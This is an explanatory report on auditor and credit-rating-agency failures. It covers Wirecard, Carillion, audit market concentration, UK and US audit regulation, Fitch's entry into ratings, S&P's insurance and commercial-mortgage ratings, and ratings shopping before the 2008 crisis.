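Much of Wirecard's reported profit came from countries where it had no licence to process payments. Wirecard said partner companies handled the payments there and its share of the income went into bank accounts held by a trustee. An auditor could check whether the money was there by asking the banks directly. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that EY had not asked a Singapore bank about its accounts between 2016 and 2018, and had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

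In October 2019 the same newspaper published documents suggesting that Wirecard had invented some of its business with the partners. Wirecard's supervisory board, the outside directors who oversee its managers, hired KPMG to investigate. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not establish whether the partners' business from 2016 to 2018 was real. The partners had not cooperated, the trustee had resigned, and KPMG had not received the bank records it needed. In June two Philippine banks told EY that documents showing €1.9 billion in Wirecard's accounts were false. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

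Who paid can't explain KPMG's success, because Wirecard paid both firms. It also seems unlikely that KPMG had better people, given its record at Carillion, although a different national partnership did that work. The two firms had different jobs. EY had to give an opinion on the full accounts every year, by a deadline, while KPMG had to test specific allegations and could report that it did not know. An annual auditor can also refuse to give an opinion for lack of evidence, but that can ruin a listed company, and EY would have had to explain why it had accepted similar evidence before. KPMG had no earlier opinions to defend, and Wirecard could not quietly shelve a bad report because it had promised to publish the findings.

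But KPMG also had a big advantage because journalists had told it where to look. EY itself became much stricter in 2020, after KPMG reported. KPMG's report also wasn't decisive at the time, since Wirecard claimed it contained no evidence of fraud.

In 2016 an EY employee warned the firm of possible fraud by senior Wirecard managers, according to the *Financial Times*. EY's anti-fraud specialists looked into a suspicious purchase in India, but Wirecard had the investigation stopped in 2018 before it reached a conclusion. Carl Bass at Andersen had also raised the right questions, and there too the client was able to stop him. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

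### Does concentration make audits worse?

These scandals happened in a concentrated market, but those at Andersen's clients began when there were still five or six large firms. In 2003 the GAO found no research linking the mergers to changes in audit quality. Other changes happened at the same time, including growth in the firms' consulting income, and experts disagreed about whether quality had fallen.

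Researchers have since tried to isolate the effect by comparing US cities, since auditors work from city offices and some cities have a more even mix of firms than others. Jeff Boone, Inder Khurana and K.K. Raman found in *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management* (2012) that companies in more concentrated cities were more likely to use optimistic estimates to reach the profit that analysts had forecast, suggesting that concentration does harm. But Nathan Newton, Dechun Wang and Michael Wilkins found in *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?* (2013) that clients had to correct their accounts more often in cities with more competition between auditors. They suggested that companies there found it easier to shop for a lenient opinion.

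A comparison of 42 countries by Jere Francis, Paul Michas and Scott Seavey (2013) may partly reconcile these results. The Big Four's clients reported more reliable profits in countries where the four together held more of the market. Their reported profits were less reliable where one or two of the four dominated the others. So a country might benefit from having large firms but suffer when they are very unequal in size.

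None of these studies is decisive, because cities and countries differ in many ways besides their auditors. But finding more corrections where there was more competition would be surprising if competition reliably improved audits.

### The challengers

In Britain, firms outside the Big Four audited 22% of public-interest entities (listed companies, banks and insurers) in 2020 and 40% in 2024, according to the Financial Reporting Council. BDO, one of the largest of these challengers, took over several audits from the Big Four. But the challengers earned only about 9% of the fees in 2024, because most of their clients were small. All 29 of the FTSE 350 companies that changed auditor that year moved from one Big Four firm to another.

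The challengers' audit quality has been disappointing. In 2025 the FRC ranked BDO worst among its peers for audit quality, and it reports a continuing gap in quality between the largest firms and the rest. In the United States, PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 34% of the BDO audits and 33% of the Grant Thornton audits they examined in 2025, compared with 8% for the Big Four (Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*).

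The comparison is a little unfair to the challengers. Small companies often have weaker controls and record-keeping, which makes them harder to audit well. GAO predicted in 2003 that the Big Four might become choosier about their smaller and riskier clients, and some of the challengers' growth may come from work the Big Four no longer wanted. A firm that quickly takes on many new clients also has to learn about them while training new staff.

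The FRC wants the challengers to grow. To give smaller firms time to improve, it may carry out fewer formal inspections in 2026 and 2027 of those that invest in their quality controls. That could work, but it carries some risk because some of these firms have weaker records.

### What Britain tried

After Carillion collapsed, the parliamentary committees asked the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to consider breaking up the Big Four. The CMA's study, published in April 2019, found that companies often chose auditors they got on well with over those likely to question them hardest. The CMA recommended three main changes instead of a full break-up.

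The first proposal was compulsory joint audits for most of the FTSE 350, in which two firms share the work and both sign the opinion. The CMA wanted at least one firm to come from outside the Big Four. Challengers would gain experience of large clients, and each firm would check the other. France has required joint audits for decades. But two auditors cost more than one, and each may leave the difficult questions to the other. The company would also still choose and pay both firms.

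The CMA also wanted the Big Four to run audit and consulting as separate businesses, each with its own management and accounts. Audit partners' pay would then depend on the audit business alone, so they would gain nothing from helping colleagues sell consulting to a client. Its third proposal was for the regulator to monitor how companies' audit committees chose and supervised auditors.

The government never made joint audits compulsory. In 2021 it proposed a weaker version, "managed shared audit", in which a challenger would audit part of a company, such as some of its subsidiaries, and a Big Four firm would take responsibility for the whole. That idea has "long since faded from discussion", according to AB magazine's *Government reneges on audit reform*. The other two proposals went ahead mostly without new laws. The Big Four agreed to separate their audit businesses by 2024 under principles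 set by the FRC, and in 2023 the FRC published a standard for audit committees.

Britain already had compulsory rotation, under European rules that took effect in 2016. A public-interest company must invite bids for its audit at least every ten years and change its auditor after 20. Rotation brings in a firm with no past opinions to protect, and the outgoing firm knows its successor will look at its work. But KPMG's 19 years at Carillion would have been within the 20-year limit. In Italy, which has required rotation since the 1970s, Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that companies' reported profits were less reliable in the first three years after a change than later. They thought new auditors needed time to learn about their clients. US law requires only the lead partner to change, so a company can keep the same firm indefinitely.

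Plans for a law to strengthen the FRC have failed. Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform* describes four major reviews of British auditing between 2018 and 2019. One of them, led by Sir John Kingman, concluded that the FRC was not fit for purpose, partly because it lacked clear legal authority. The government shelved an audit bill in November 2023, a new government revived it in July 2024, and ministers abandoned it in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Audit reform*, they wanted to promote growth and reduce burdens on companies, thought audits had improved since 2018, and said Parliament was short of time.

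ICAEW's *Government abandons audit reform bill* reported that the minister responsible still promised to give the FRC a proper legal basis "as soon as parliamentary time allows", but did not set a date. The FRC's chief executive, Richard Moriarty, had urged the government to legislate in "peacetime" rather than after another scandal, according to City AM's *FRC chief urges audit reform before next scandal*. He also said that work at the largest firms had improved steadily since 2018, and credited closer supervision. If he is right, the FRC achieved a good deal without the new law, although he was partly judging his own organization's work.

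### Are American audits getting better?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to replace the system in which large firms inspected one another. PCAOB inspectors examine parts of selected audits from each firm. The most closely watched figure is the share of those audits in which the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

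For the Big Four, that share was 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). It then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Most other kinds of firm also improved, according to the figures reported by Jha.

| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US Big Four | 20% | 8% |
| US Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton together | 26% | 13% |
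| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
| All firms | 38% | 23% |

George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, thought the Big Four's inspection results seemed too good. In *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculated that chance was very unlikely to explain the 12-point drop in their deficiency rate in 2025. Extending the recent trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%. That accounts for three to six points of the drop, so something else must explain the rest.

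Kramer suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient. The SEC, which oversees it, replaced all but one of its board members and made it cut its budget and staff. Before the PCAOB publishes an inspection report, the audit firm can ask the board to change the findings and can then appeal to the SEC. All four 2025 reports had the same date, but the 2026 reports have three different dates between May and July. The last was for EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%. Kramer thinks the most likely explanation for the delays is that some firms challenged their findings, but the process is secret and he admits that any answer is speculation. The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at EY, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). Kramer asked whether Logothetis had stayed out of decisions about EY, but had no evidence that he had taken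 part in them.

Some evidence suggests that audits got better. Flook notes that preliminary findings had already shown an improvement in 2025, before the new board took office. Results also improved at small firms with little political influence, so favouritism towards the Big Four can't be the whole explanation. If inspectors had become more lenient with everyone, results would probably have improved at the global networks' foreign members too, but they did not. However, the mix of firms changes from year to year, because the PCAOB inspects many of them only once every three years.

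Compared with the older figures, 8% also looks less unusual. The Big Four's rate more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, and their audits probably did not get twice as bad in that time. The pandemic may have made audits harder, but stricter inspections could also have raised the rate, in which case more lenient inspections could lower it again.

Corrections to clients' accounts are also too rare to show whether audits are improving, and some errors take years to emerge. Only one of 312 inspected audits led to a correction of the client's accounts in 2025, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. The center, which represents the audit profession, points out that a poor audit does not mean the accounts were wrong. A better test would be for one team to re-inspect a mixture of audits from 2024 and 2025 without knowing what the first inspectors had found.

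Audits probably did improve, since the rate was already falling under the previous board, but it is doubtful that they improved as much as the figures suggest. Logothetis said in October 2026 that the PCAOB was still working out what caused the change.

Punishments for auditors have also become rarer. The SEC and the PCAOB began 39 cases against auditors in 2025, down from 58 the year before, and penalties fell by 66% to $17.9 million, according to The Brattle Group (2026). The PCAOB imposed 98% of its 2025 penalties before its chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July. Cases usually concern work done years earlier, so better audits would not explain such a sudden stop, though they could reduce the number of cases over time.

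The PCAOB has survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it. In August 2026 it said it would close the office that represents investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it approved a five-year plan and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board intends to find weak audits faster but to concentrate its enforcement on misconduct that has caused demonstrable financial harm.

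The second part of that plan would delay punishment. KPMG approved Carillion's accounts four months before the company admitted how much its contracts had lost, and EY approved Wirecard's accounts for years. A regulator that waited for demonstrable harm would have had no case against either firm until investors had lost their money.

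## Fitch and later entrants to the ratings market

Between the mid-1990s and 2007, Fitch grew from a minor agency into a serious competitor to Moody's and S&P. It grew faster in some industries than in others, which let economists compare what happened to ratings in each. In auditing, no firm has grown large enough to challenge the Big Four since Andersen collapsed, so nobody knows how they would respond to a new rival.

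The best-known comparison found that ratings from Moody's and S&P became more generous and less informative as Fitch grew. Part of that finding is now in doubt, and evidence from other markets is mixed. S&P was stricter than the incumbent when it began rating insurers, but more lenient than its rivals when it was trying to win back business in commercial mortgages.

### How Fitch grew

Fitch was founded in 1913, but it was much smaller than Moody's and S&P until new managers brought in capital in 1989. In 1997 it merged with IBCA, which specialized in rating financial institutions, and in 2000 it bought two more agencies. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007.

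Fitch's share grew unevenly across industries. In real estate, its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006. In the industry group that covers airlines, shipping, trucking and pipelines, it rose only from 12% to 15%.

Fitch's ratings also came to matter more. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, ran a bond index that separated investment-grade bonds from junk. Until July 2005 the index used the lower of the Moody's and S&P ratings, so a bond rated BBB-minus by one and BB-plus by the other counted as junk. After that it used the middle of the Moody's, S&P and Fitch ratings, so an investment-grade rating from Fitch could lift such a bond to investment grade.

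### What happened to the incumbents' ratings

Becker and Milbourn measured competition by Fitch's share of the bond ratings in each of 24 industries in each year from 1995 to 2006, using about 1.1 million ratings. They would have preferred Fitch's share of revenue, but could not get the agencies' prices.

Their method removes the effects of anything that affected all industries in the same year, such as a recession, and of any permanent difference between industries. This let them test whether ratings rose more in industries where Fitch grew fast, such as real estate, than in those where it hardly grew, such as transport. In a stricter version, they followed the same companies over time and adjusted for 18 measures of size, profit and debt from the companies' accounts.

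Ratings rose more where Fitch grew more. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) went with a rating one notch higher for about one company in five. In the stricter version, this fell to one in nine and the result was only weakly significant. For individual bonds, the figure was about one in 17. The effect was larger for companies with a lot of debt, which have the most to gain from a better rating.

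Becker and Milbourn then looked at about 111,000 bond trades by insurance companies. Investors normally demand a higher yield on a bond with a lower rating. If ratings become less informative, investors should rely on them less, and the difference in yield between a high rating and a low one should shrink. The difference was about a third smaller where Fitch had 31% of ratings than where it had 13%.

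They also tested how well S&P's ratings predicted default within three years. Where Fitch had 13% of ratings, speculative-grade companies (those below investment grade) were 7.7 times as likely to default as investment-grade ones. Where Fitch had 31%, they were only 2.2 times as likely. A ratio of 1 would mean that both groups were equally likely to default, so on these figures the distinction between them had lost most of its value for predicting default.

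But the two ratios come from a simple calculation that doesn't control for the year, the industry or the companies' accounts, and the sample contained fewer than 200 defaults. The published estimates imply that as Fitch's share rose, the default rate fell from roughly 2.4% to 1.0% for speculative-grade companies and rose from roughly 0.3% to 0.5% for investment-grade companies. Most of the change in the ratio therefore came from the lower default rate among speculative-grade companies.

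Lenient ratings would not have that effect. Moving the best speculative-grade companies up to investment grade leaves behind companies that are weaker on average, so the speculative-grade default rate should rise. Timing is a likelier explanation. Fitch was smallest in the late 1990s, and companies rated then had to survive the 2001 recession, while those rated a few years later had an easier time.

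When Becker and Milbourn allowed the link between ratings and defaults to differ by year and by industry, the estimated effect of competition was about half as large as in their main test and only weakly significant. S&P's ratings probably predicted defaults less well where Fitch was strong, but the fall from 7.7 to 2.2 overstates the difference.

### Was Fitch the cause?

Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch had grown faster in industries that were borrowing more or earning higher profits, as it might have if it had grown fastest where ratings were going to rise anyway. They also found that companies' accounts predicted default equally well whether Fitch's share was large or small, so Fitch had not simply moved into industries where defaults were hard to foresee.

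A further check used a predicted share in place of Fitch's actual one. The prediction for each industry followed a straight line from Fitch's share in 1995 to about 35%, its median share in 2006. Fitch's predicted share therefore rose by 30 points over the period in an industry where it began at 5%, but by only five points where it began at 30%. A boom in one industry in 2002 can't have affected that prediction.

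Ratings also rose with the predicted share. But with all the controls included, the result was 15 times as large as the ordinary estimate. It implied that a 14-point increase in Fitch's share would raise the average rating by 1.7 notches, which is hard to believe. Becker and Milbourn advised against drawing strong conclusions from the estimate's size.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, argued that differences between industries could still explain the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings. If property companies were becoming safer in ways their accounts didn't show while Fitch happened to be hiring property specialists, ratings and Fitch's share would rise together without either causing the other. After controlling for unobserved industry differences, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

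Using the predicted share only partly addresses this objection. The prediction assumes that Fitch grew steadily in industries where it started small, so any other steady change in those industries could be mistaken for an effect of competition. The claim that Fitch's growth raised ratings is therefore doubtful, particularly since the evidence for it was already weak in the stricter version of Becker and Milbourn's test.

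The evidence that ratings became less informative is harder to dismiss. If companies had become safer, their ratings would have risen, but there is no obvious reason those ratings would have told investors less about which companies would default. Even so, the default estimate halved once the link between ratings and default could vary by industry and year, so I would not call this finding settled either.

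Evidence from outside the United States is consistent with Becker and Milbourn's. Mingyi Hung, Shiheng Wang and colleagues studied corporate ratings around the world and found that global agencies gave more inflated ratings after losing market power, according to a summary by their university, HKUST (2023). They explained in *How Rating Agencies’ Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that they had expected this because an agency's reputation suffers when its ratings prove too high but not when they prove too low. An agency with a large market share has more future business to lose, so it tends to be stricter.

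That reasoning also suggests a dominant agency may be too strict. If so, some of the rise in ratings after a rival arrives could be a correction, and only tests against yields or defaults can show whether ratings have become worse. Bae, Driss and Roberts (2017) reviewed the research in *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* and described the evidence on corporate bonds as mixed and the question as open.

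### Lost rents or ratings shopping?

If competition did loosen the incumbents' ratings, Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that it reduced the reputation rents of Moody's and S&P (R in the earlier inequality). Ratings shopping fits the facts less well, since Moody's and S&P rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated. Becker and Milbourn measured the ratings that Moody's and S&P published, and adding a Fitch rating would not change those.

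Bonds with a Fitch rating also tended to have slightly lower ratings from Moody's and S&P than similar bonds without one, perhaps because disappointed borrowers went to Fitch for another opinion. That would make ratings from Moody's and S&P look lower where Fitch was busiest, but Becker and Milbourn found that they were higher there.

The case for lost rents still rests mostly on ruling out other explanations, because nobody measured the rents. Moody's revenue rose almost fivefold between 1997 and 2007, which hardly suggests that the company had less to lose. Becker and Milbourn reply that most of the growth came from complex securities outside their study, and that the incumbents' future profits would have been even larger without Fitch. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that anyone at Moody's or S&P cared less about their firm's reputation because of Fitch.

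### S&P and the insurers

In 2002 Raymond McDaniel of Moody's told the SEC that new agencies had historically tried to attract borrowers by offering higher ratings. But S&P had recently done the reverse in another market, and McDaniel had an obvious interest in discouraging new agencies.

For most of the 20th century, A.M. Best rated the ability of American insurers to pay claims, with almost no competition. It drew criticism after a liability insurance crisis in the mid-1980s. Several natural disasters then bankrupted many insurers in the early 1990s. S&P began to rate insurers in the late 1980s. It gave full ratings to only 25 property and liability insurers in 1992, but to more than 250 by the end of the decade. The insurers paid for these ratings, as borrowers do for bond ratings.

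*Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) explains why a stricter rating could attract customers. Suppose Best gives the same grade to every insurer whose chance of failing within a year is between 0.1% and 0.5%. Someone who sees only the grade might assume a chance of about 0.3%. An insurer whose real chance is 0.1% would therefore look riskier than it is, so it would pay for a second grade that only insurers below 0.2% can get. It would gain nothing from a second grade as broad as Best's.

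To test this, they used each insurer's published accounts to estimate its chance of failing. From 1989 to 1998, the average insurer with an S&P rating was 56% less likely to fail within a year than the average insurer with a Best rating, yet the two agencies' average ratings were similar. Where both agencies rated the same insurer, S&P gave the lower rating in 38% of cases and the higher one in 4%.

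Insurers that expected a good rating were more likely to ask S&P for one, which could hide part of the difference in strictness between S&P and Best. After adjusting for that, Doherty and his colleagues estimated that S&P's ratings were 0.43 of a grade stricter than Best's, where a grade is a broad category such as "superior" or "excellent", not a notch. The result depends partly on how one matches the two scales. They matched S&P's AAA with all of Best's top category, which makes S&P look strict at that end, but they report similar results from other ways of matching the scales.

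Best also began to reveal more about insurers. In 1992 it split its A+ grade into A++ and A+ and set a higher standard for A++. The researchers estimated that A++ insurers had an average 0.18% chance of failing each year, compared with 0.27% for A+ insurers, so customers could now distinguish two groups that had shared a grade. Best may have had other reasons for the change, and Doherty and colleagues don't treat the timing as proof.

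In 1999 the economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed that a monopoly rater can make the most money by revealing almost nothing, while competition forces raters to reveal everything. His model assumes that raters know the truth and never lie, so it leaves out the main danger in the bond market, which is inaccurate ratings.

### Commercial mortgages after 2008

A commercial mortgage-backed security gives investors a claim on the payments from a bundle of loans on offices, shops, hotels and blocks of flats. The bank that assembles the bundle divides it into slices called tranches. The AAA tranches get their money first, and the lowest tranche takes the first losses. If the tranches below AAA make up 20% of the bundle, AAA investors lose nothing until losses exceed 20% of the bundle.

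The agencies decide how large that cushion must be. On a bundle worth $1 billion, an agency that demands a 20% cushion lets the bank sell $800 million of AAA bonds, while a rival that accepts 15% lets it sell $850 million. Investors accept lower interest on AAA bonds, so the bank earns more by hiring the rival.

Banks can find out in advance which agency will be most generous. *Reputation and competition in the credit ratings market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) describes how a bank privately shows a planned deal to several agencies, hears how large a cushion each would require, and then decides which to hire. It usually hires two. *Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market* (Cohen, 2011) points out that such shopping can also encourage catering.

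McDaniel, by then chief executive of Moody's, had complained about this kind of competition in a 2007 memo quoted in Patterson's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014). He wrote that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends" and that some parts of the market penalized it by giving work to whichever agency required the smallest cushion for the top rating.

Flynn and Ghent (2018), in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, found that new agencies gave higher ratings than the incumbents after the financial crisis. The gap was especially wide for interest-only tranches, which receive leftover interest but no principal. They also found suggestive evidence that the incumbents became more generous as the newcomers' share grew. This happened when an honest newcomer should have had an unusually good chance, because the large agencies had lost much of their credibility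 over home-loan securities and there was less fee income to gain from inflating ratings.

S&P, an incumbent, then behaved like a newcomer. In December 2010 it changed how it calculated whether a property's income would cover its loan payments. According to the SEC, S&P based its ratings on the new method but kept showing figures from the old one in its reports to investors. S&P discovered the inconsistency in July 2011, after investors asked questions, and withdrew its preliminary ratings from a nearly complete deal, which then fell through.

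For more than a year afterwards, S&P got no work on "fusion" deals, which mix large and small loans and made up about a third of the market. It published new criteria in 2012 and gradually won business back. Baghai and Becker compared S&P's ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave the same tranches. S&P's ratings were no higher than the others before the mistake, but were 0.1 to 0.3 notches higher on average after it.

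The difference was greater on large deals and for banks that issued many of these securities, presumably S&P's most valuable potential clients. S&P did not become more generous relative to its rivals in rating other commercial mortgage securities, where it had not lost its place. In a later version of the paper, *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, Baghai and Becker reported that S&P's easier standard coincided with a partial recovery in the number of deals it rated.

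This evidence is stronger than the Fitch study's because it compares ratings of the same security and the loss of business was sudden. But a rating appears only if the bank hires the agency. After 2011, banks may have hired S&P mainly for deals it happened to rate generously, which would make its standard look looser than it was. Selective hiring can't be the full explanation, because the SEC later fined S&P for misconduct over the 2012 criteria and barred it from a large part of the market, as ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in Property Bonds* (2017) recounted.

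S&P returned to the market for commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) in early 2016 after a year's ban, and investors feared an "arms race" among the agencies, according to GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies approach a crossroad in CMBS*. Moody's was then arguing that it could accept larger loans against the same property in single-borrower deals, because few such loans had defaulted. Moody's may have been right, since a looser standard is not always worse. But with few defaults as evidence, investors could not easily tell whether an agency had revised its standard honestly or to please issuers.

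### When strictness sells

Clients paid S&P for both its strict insurance ratings and its lenient mortgage ratings, so the issuer-pays model alone cannot explain the difference. An entrant can attract clients with stricter ratings if some clients are safer than their current ratings suggest and have customers who care about safety. Insurers that sold complicated policies to businesses were more likely to buy an S&P rating, while those that sold mainly home and car insurance were less likely to, probably because state guarantee funds protect their customers if the insurer fails.

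A bank selling mortgage securities has little reason to hire a strict rating agency. AAA is the top grade whichever agency gives it, and a stricter standard makes the AAA tranches smaller. The bank would benefit only if investors paid noticeably more for a strict agency's AAA than for a lenient one's.

In 2003 the SEC made DBRS, a Canadian agency, a nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO), so its ratings counted under regulations that relied on ratings, as those from Moody's and S&P already did. Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan found that borrowing then became cheaper for companies that DBRS had rated above Moody's and S&P, particularly around the investment-grade line. Borrowing costs didn't change for companies that DBRS had rated the same or lower. If investors had come to trust DBRS more, its low ratings should have affected borrowing costs too, so the benefit seems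 to have come from the regulatory status of its high ratings.

The effect of a new agency also depends on whether its rating is added to an existing one or replaces it. Best rated about 95% of insurers in 2000, so most S&P ratings appeared alongside one from Best and readers could compare the two. By the mid-2010s seven or eight agencies were competing to rate commercial mortgage securities, and a bank that hired two of them could ignore the rest. A lenient agency could therefore replace a strict one without investors learning how the strict one would have rated the securities.

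Companies that issue corporate bonds can't hide the ratings that Moody's and S&P give them, but those near the investment-grade line still have a strong reason to want leniency. In *Tiebreaker*, Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009) found that Fitch's rating mattered most when Moody's and S&P had put a bond on opposite sides of that line. This may help explain why the evidence of inflated ratings is weaker for corporate bonds than for mortgage securities.

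The number of incumbents could matter too. S&P ended a monopoly in insurance ratings, whereas Fitch joined two established agencies, and a second opinion may add more than a third one does. There are too few cases to separate this from the other differences.

Investors can make leniency less profitable by refusing to buy leniently rated bonds. ThinkAdvisor reported that ratings shopping in commercial mortgage bonds eased in 2016, partly because investors had pushed back. The easing either did not last or did not spread to related securities. In 2017 Kroll relaxed some tests for apartment-building loans in another kind of commercial property security, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation quoted by Richter (2020). In March 2019 DBRS, which had lost ground to a competitor, adopted a new model that assumed fewer defaults on apartment buildings than on other property. DBRS said the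 new model made better predictions.

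## Ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis

Banks also bargained with agencies over the cushion beneath AAA bonds in securities backed by home loans, where far more money was at stake. From 2000 to 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS) and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle pieces of other securities. These totals come from *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crash. By 2006, complex securities like these brought in 44% of Moody's revenue, compared with 32% from corporate bonds.

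Banks played the agencies off against each other, and there is good evidence that the agencies loosened their standards in response. But the agencies also badly misjudged house prices, and for the worst securities that mistake probably mattered more.

### From home loans to AAA bonds

Suppose a bank buys 4,000 home loans of $250,000 each, a pool worth $1 billion. Many of the borrowers have poor credit, so no cautious pension fund would want the loans themselves. The bank divides the pool into tranches, as in a commercial mortgage deal. The lower tranches make up 20% of the pool and absorb losses first, which protects the remaining $800 million AAA tranche.

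A rating agency has to decide whether a 20% cushion is enough to protect the AAA tranche. The pool's loss depends on how many borrowers default and how much the bank recovers by selling their homes. If 20% of borrowers default and the sales recover 60% of the debt on those homes, the pool loses 8%. If 40% default during a housing slump and the sales recover only half, the pool loses 20%, which is the most it can lose before the AAA tranche takes losses.

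The agency's model estimates the chance of each level of loss, and the agency sets a maximum for the chance that an AAA tranche will lose money. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) reports that Fitch's limit for a seven-year CDO was 0.08%, or one in 1,250. If the model estimates that the chance of a loss above 20% is below the limit, the bank can sell $800 million of AAA bonds.

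The answer depends heavily on whether borrowers default together. Say each has a 10% chance of defaulting. If the defaults were independent, like coin tosses, the share of the 4,000 borrowers who defaulted would almost never exceed 12%. The pool would then lose no more than 6% even if the bank recovered only half of each bad loan, and an agency could rate 94% of it AAA. But borrowers who cannot pay can usually sell or refinance while house prices are rising, and they all lose that option when prices fall. The model therefore needs an estimate of how often house prices fall nationwide, and records from years of rising prices contain little information about that.

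A small change in the agency's model can save the bank a lot of money. Suppose AAA investors accept 5.5% interest and buyers of the lower tranches demand 7.5% on average. If the agency cuts the cushion from 20% to 18%, the bank can move $20 million of bonds into the AAA tranche without changing the underlying loans, and pay two percentage points less interest on those bonds. That saves $400,000 a year, or $2 million over five years.

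A CDO repeated the process with tranches in place of loans. A bank would gather, for example, the BBB tranches of a hundred mortgage pools and divide the payments from them into new tranches. An agency might rate three quarters of the new bundle AAA if it modeled the hundred tranches as unlikely to fail together, although one national fall in house prices could wipe out most of them.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission pointed out that CDOs created new demand for the lower tranches of mortgage pools, which had been hard to sell. Generous CDO ratings therefore helped to pay for more risky home loans. Griffin and Tang found that AAA tranches made up 84% of the CDO debt in their data by value, compared with about 12% for AAA bonds in corporate debt.

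### How banks chose an agency

The agencies gave CDO designers free copies of their rating software, so a bank often knew what the model would allow before it asked for a rating. The bank then proposed a structure and argued with the agency's analysts over the assumptions. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) describes how a banker could choose what to tell one agency about another's preliminary view. A bank that disliked the result could pay a small fee to break the contract, and investors would never learn of the rating it had turned down.

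Two former managers at Moody's described the pressure from banks to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the team that rated CDOs of mortgage securities, said everyone understood that a banker turned down by one agency could easily go to another. He had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal, and the banker got two AAA ratings anyway by hiring a different agency. Gary Witt said banks readily threatened to drop an agency from a deal to get their way on any disputed point.

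S&P's staff had similar worries. In a May 2004 e-mail among the exhibits of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, an employee wrote, "We just lost a huge Mizuho RMBS deal to Moody's". The employee blamed S&P's criteria and treated the loss as more serious than an ordinary lost deal. In March 2005 an S&P analyst complained that the firm could have released a new mortgage model months earlier if it had not been adjusting the figures to preserve its market share.

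Senior managers also knew of the danger. Patterson quotes a 2007 memo in which Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, complained that ratings quality had few supporters and warned that unchecked competition of this kind could "place the entire financial system at risk".

S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had examined the firm and found no evidence that it had compromised its standards to please issuers. The SEC's examiners had reviewed more than two million e-mails from the agencies and published only a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst worried that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk but added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

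A few bad messages in two million prove little about ordinary practice. The managers' testimony is more useful because it describes how banks normally behaved, although it can't show how often an agency gave in. The Senate subcommittee (2011), which described its two-year inquiry as bipartisan, also relied mainly on internal documents and testimony. Its report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, blamed pressure from banks and the agencies' pursuit of market share, along with poor models and too few staff.

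### What became of the AAA ratings

Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. It eventually downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006.

The agencies began reversing their ratings in mid-2007, well after the housing market had turned. In the first two weeks of July, they gave investment-grade ratings to more than 2,000 mortgage bonds and CDOs, the Center for Public Integrity reported. On 10 July, Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds and S&P put $7.35 billion under review. Thousands more downgrades followed within months. According to Insurance Journal (2011), the Senate subcommittee's staff said the sudden downgrades, perhaps more than any other single event, were the immediate trigger of the financial crisis.

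By the end of July 2009, only 37% of the AAA ratings in Griffin and Tang's sample of CDOs were still in place. The extent of the downgrades depended on what a CDO contained.

| What the CDO held | Share of AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|
| Mostly mortgage-backed securities | 78.6% |
| Tranches of other CDOs | 63.0% |
| Company loans | 30.0% |
| Bonds | 24.0% |

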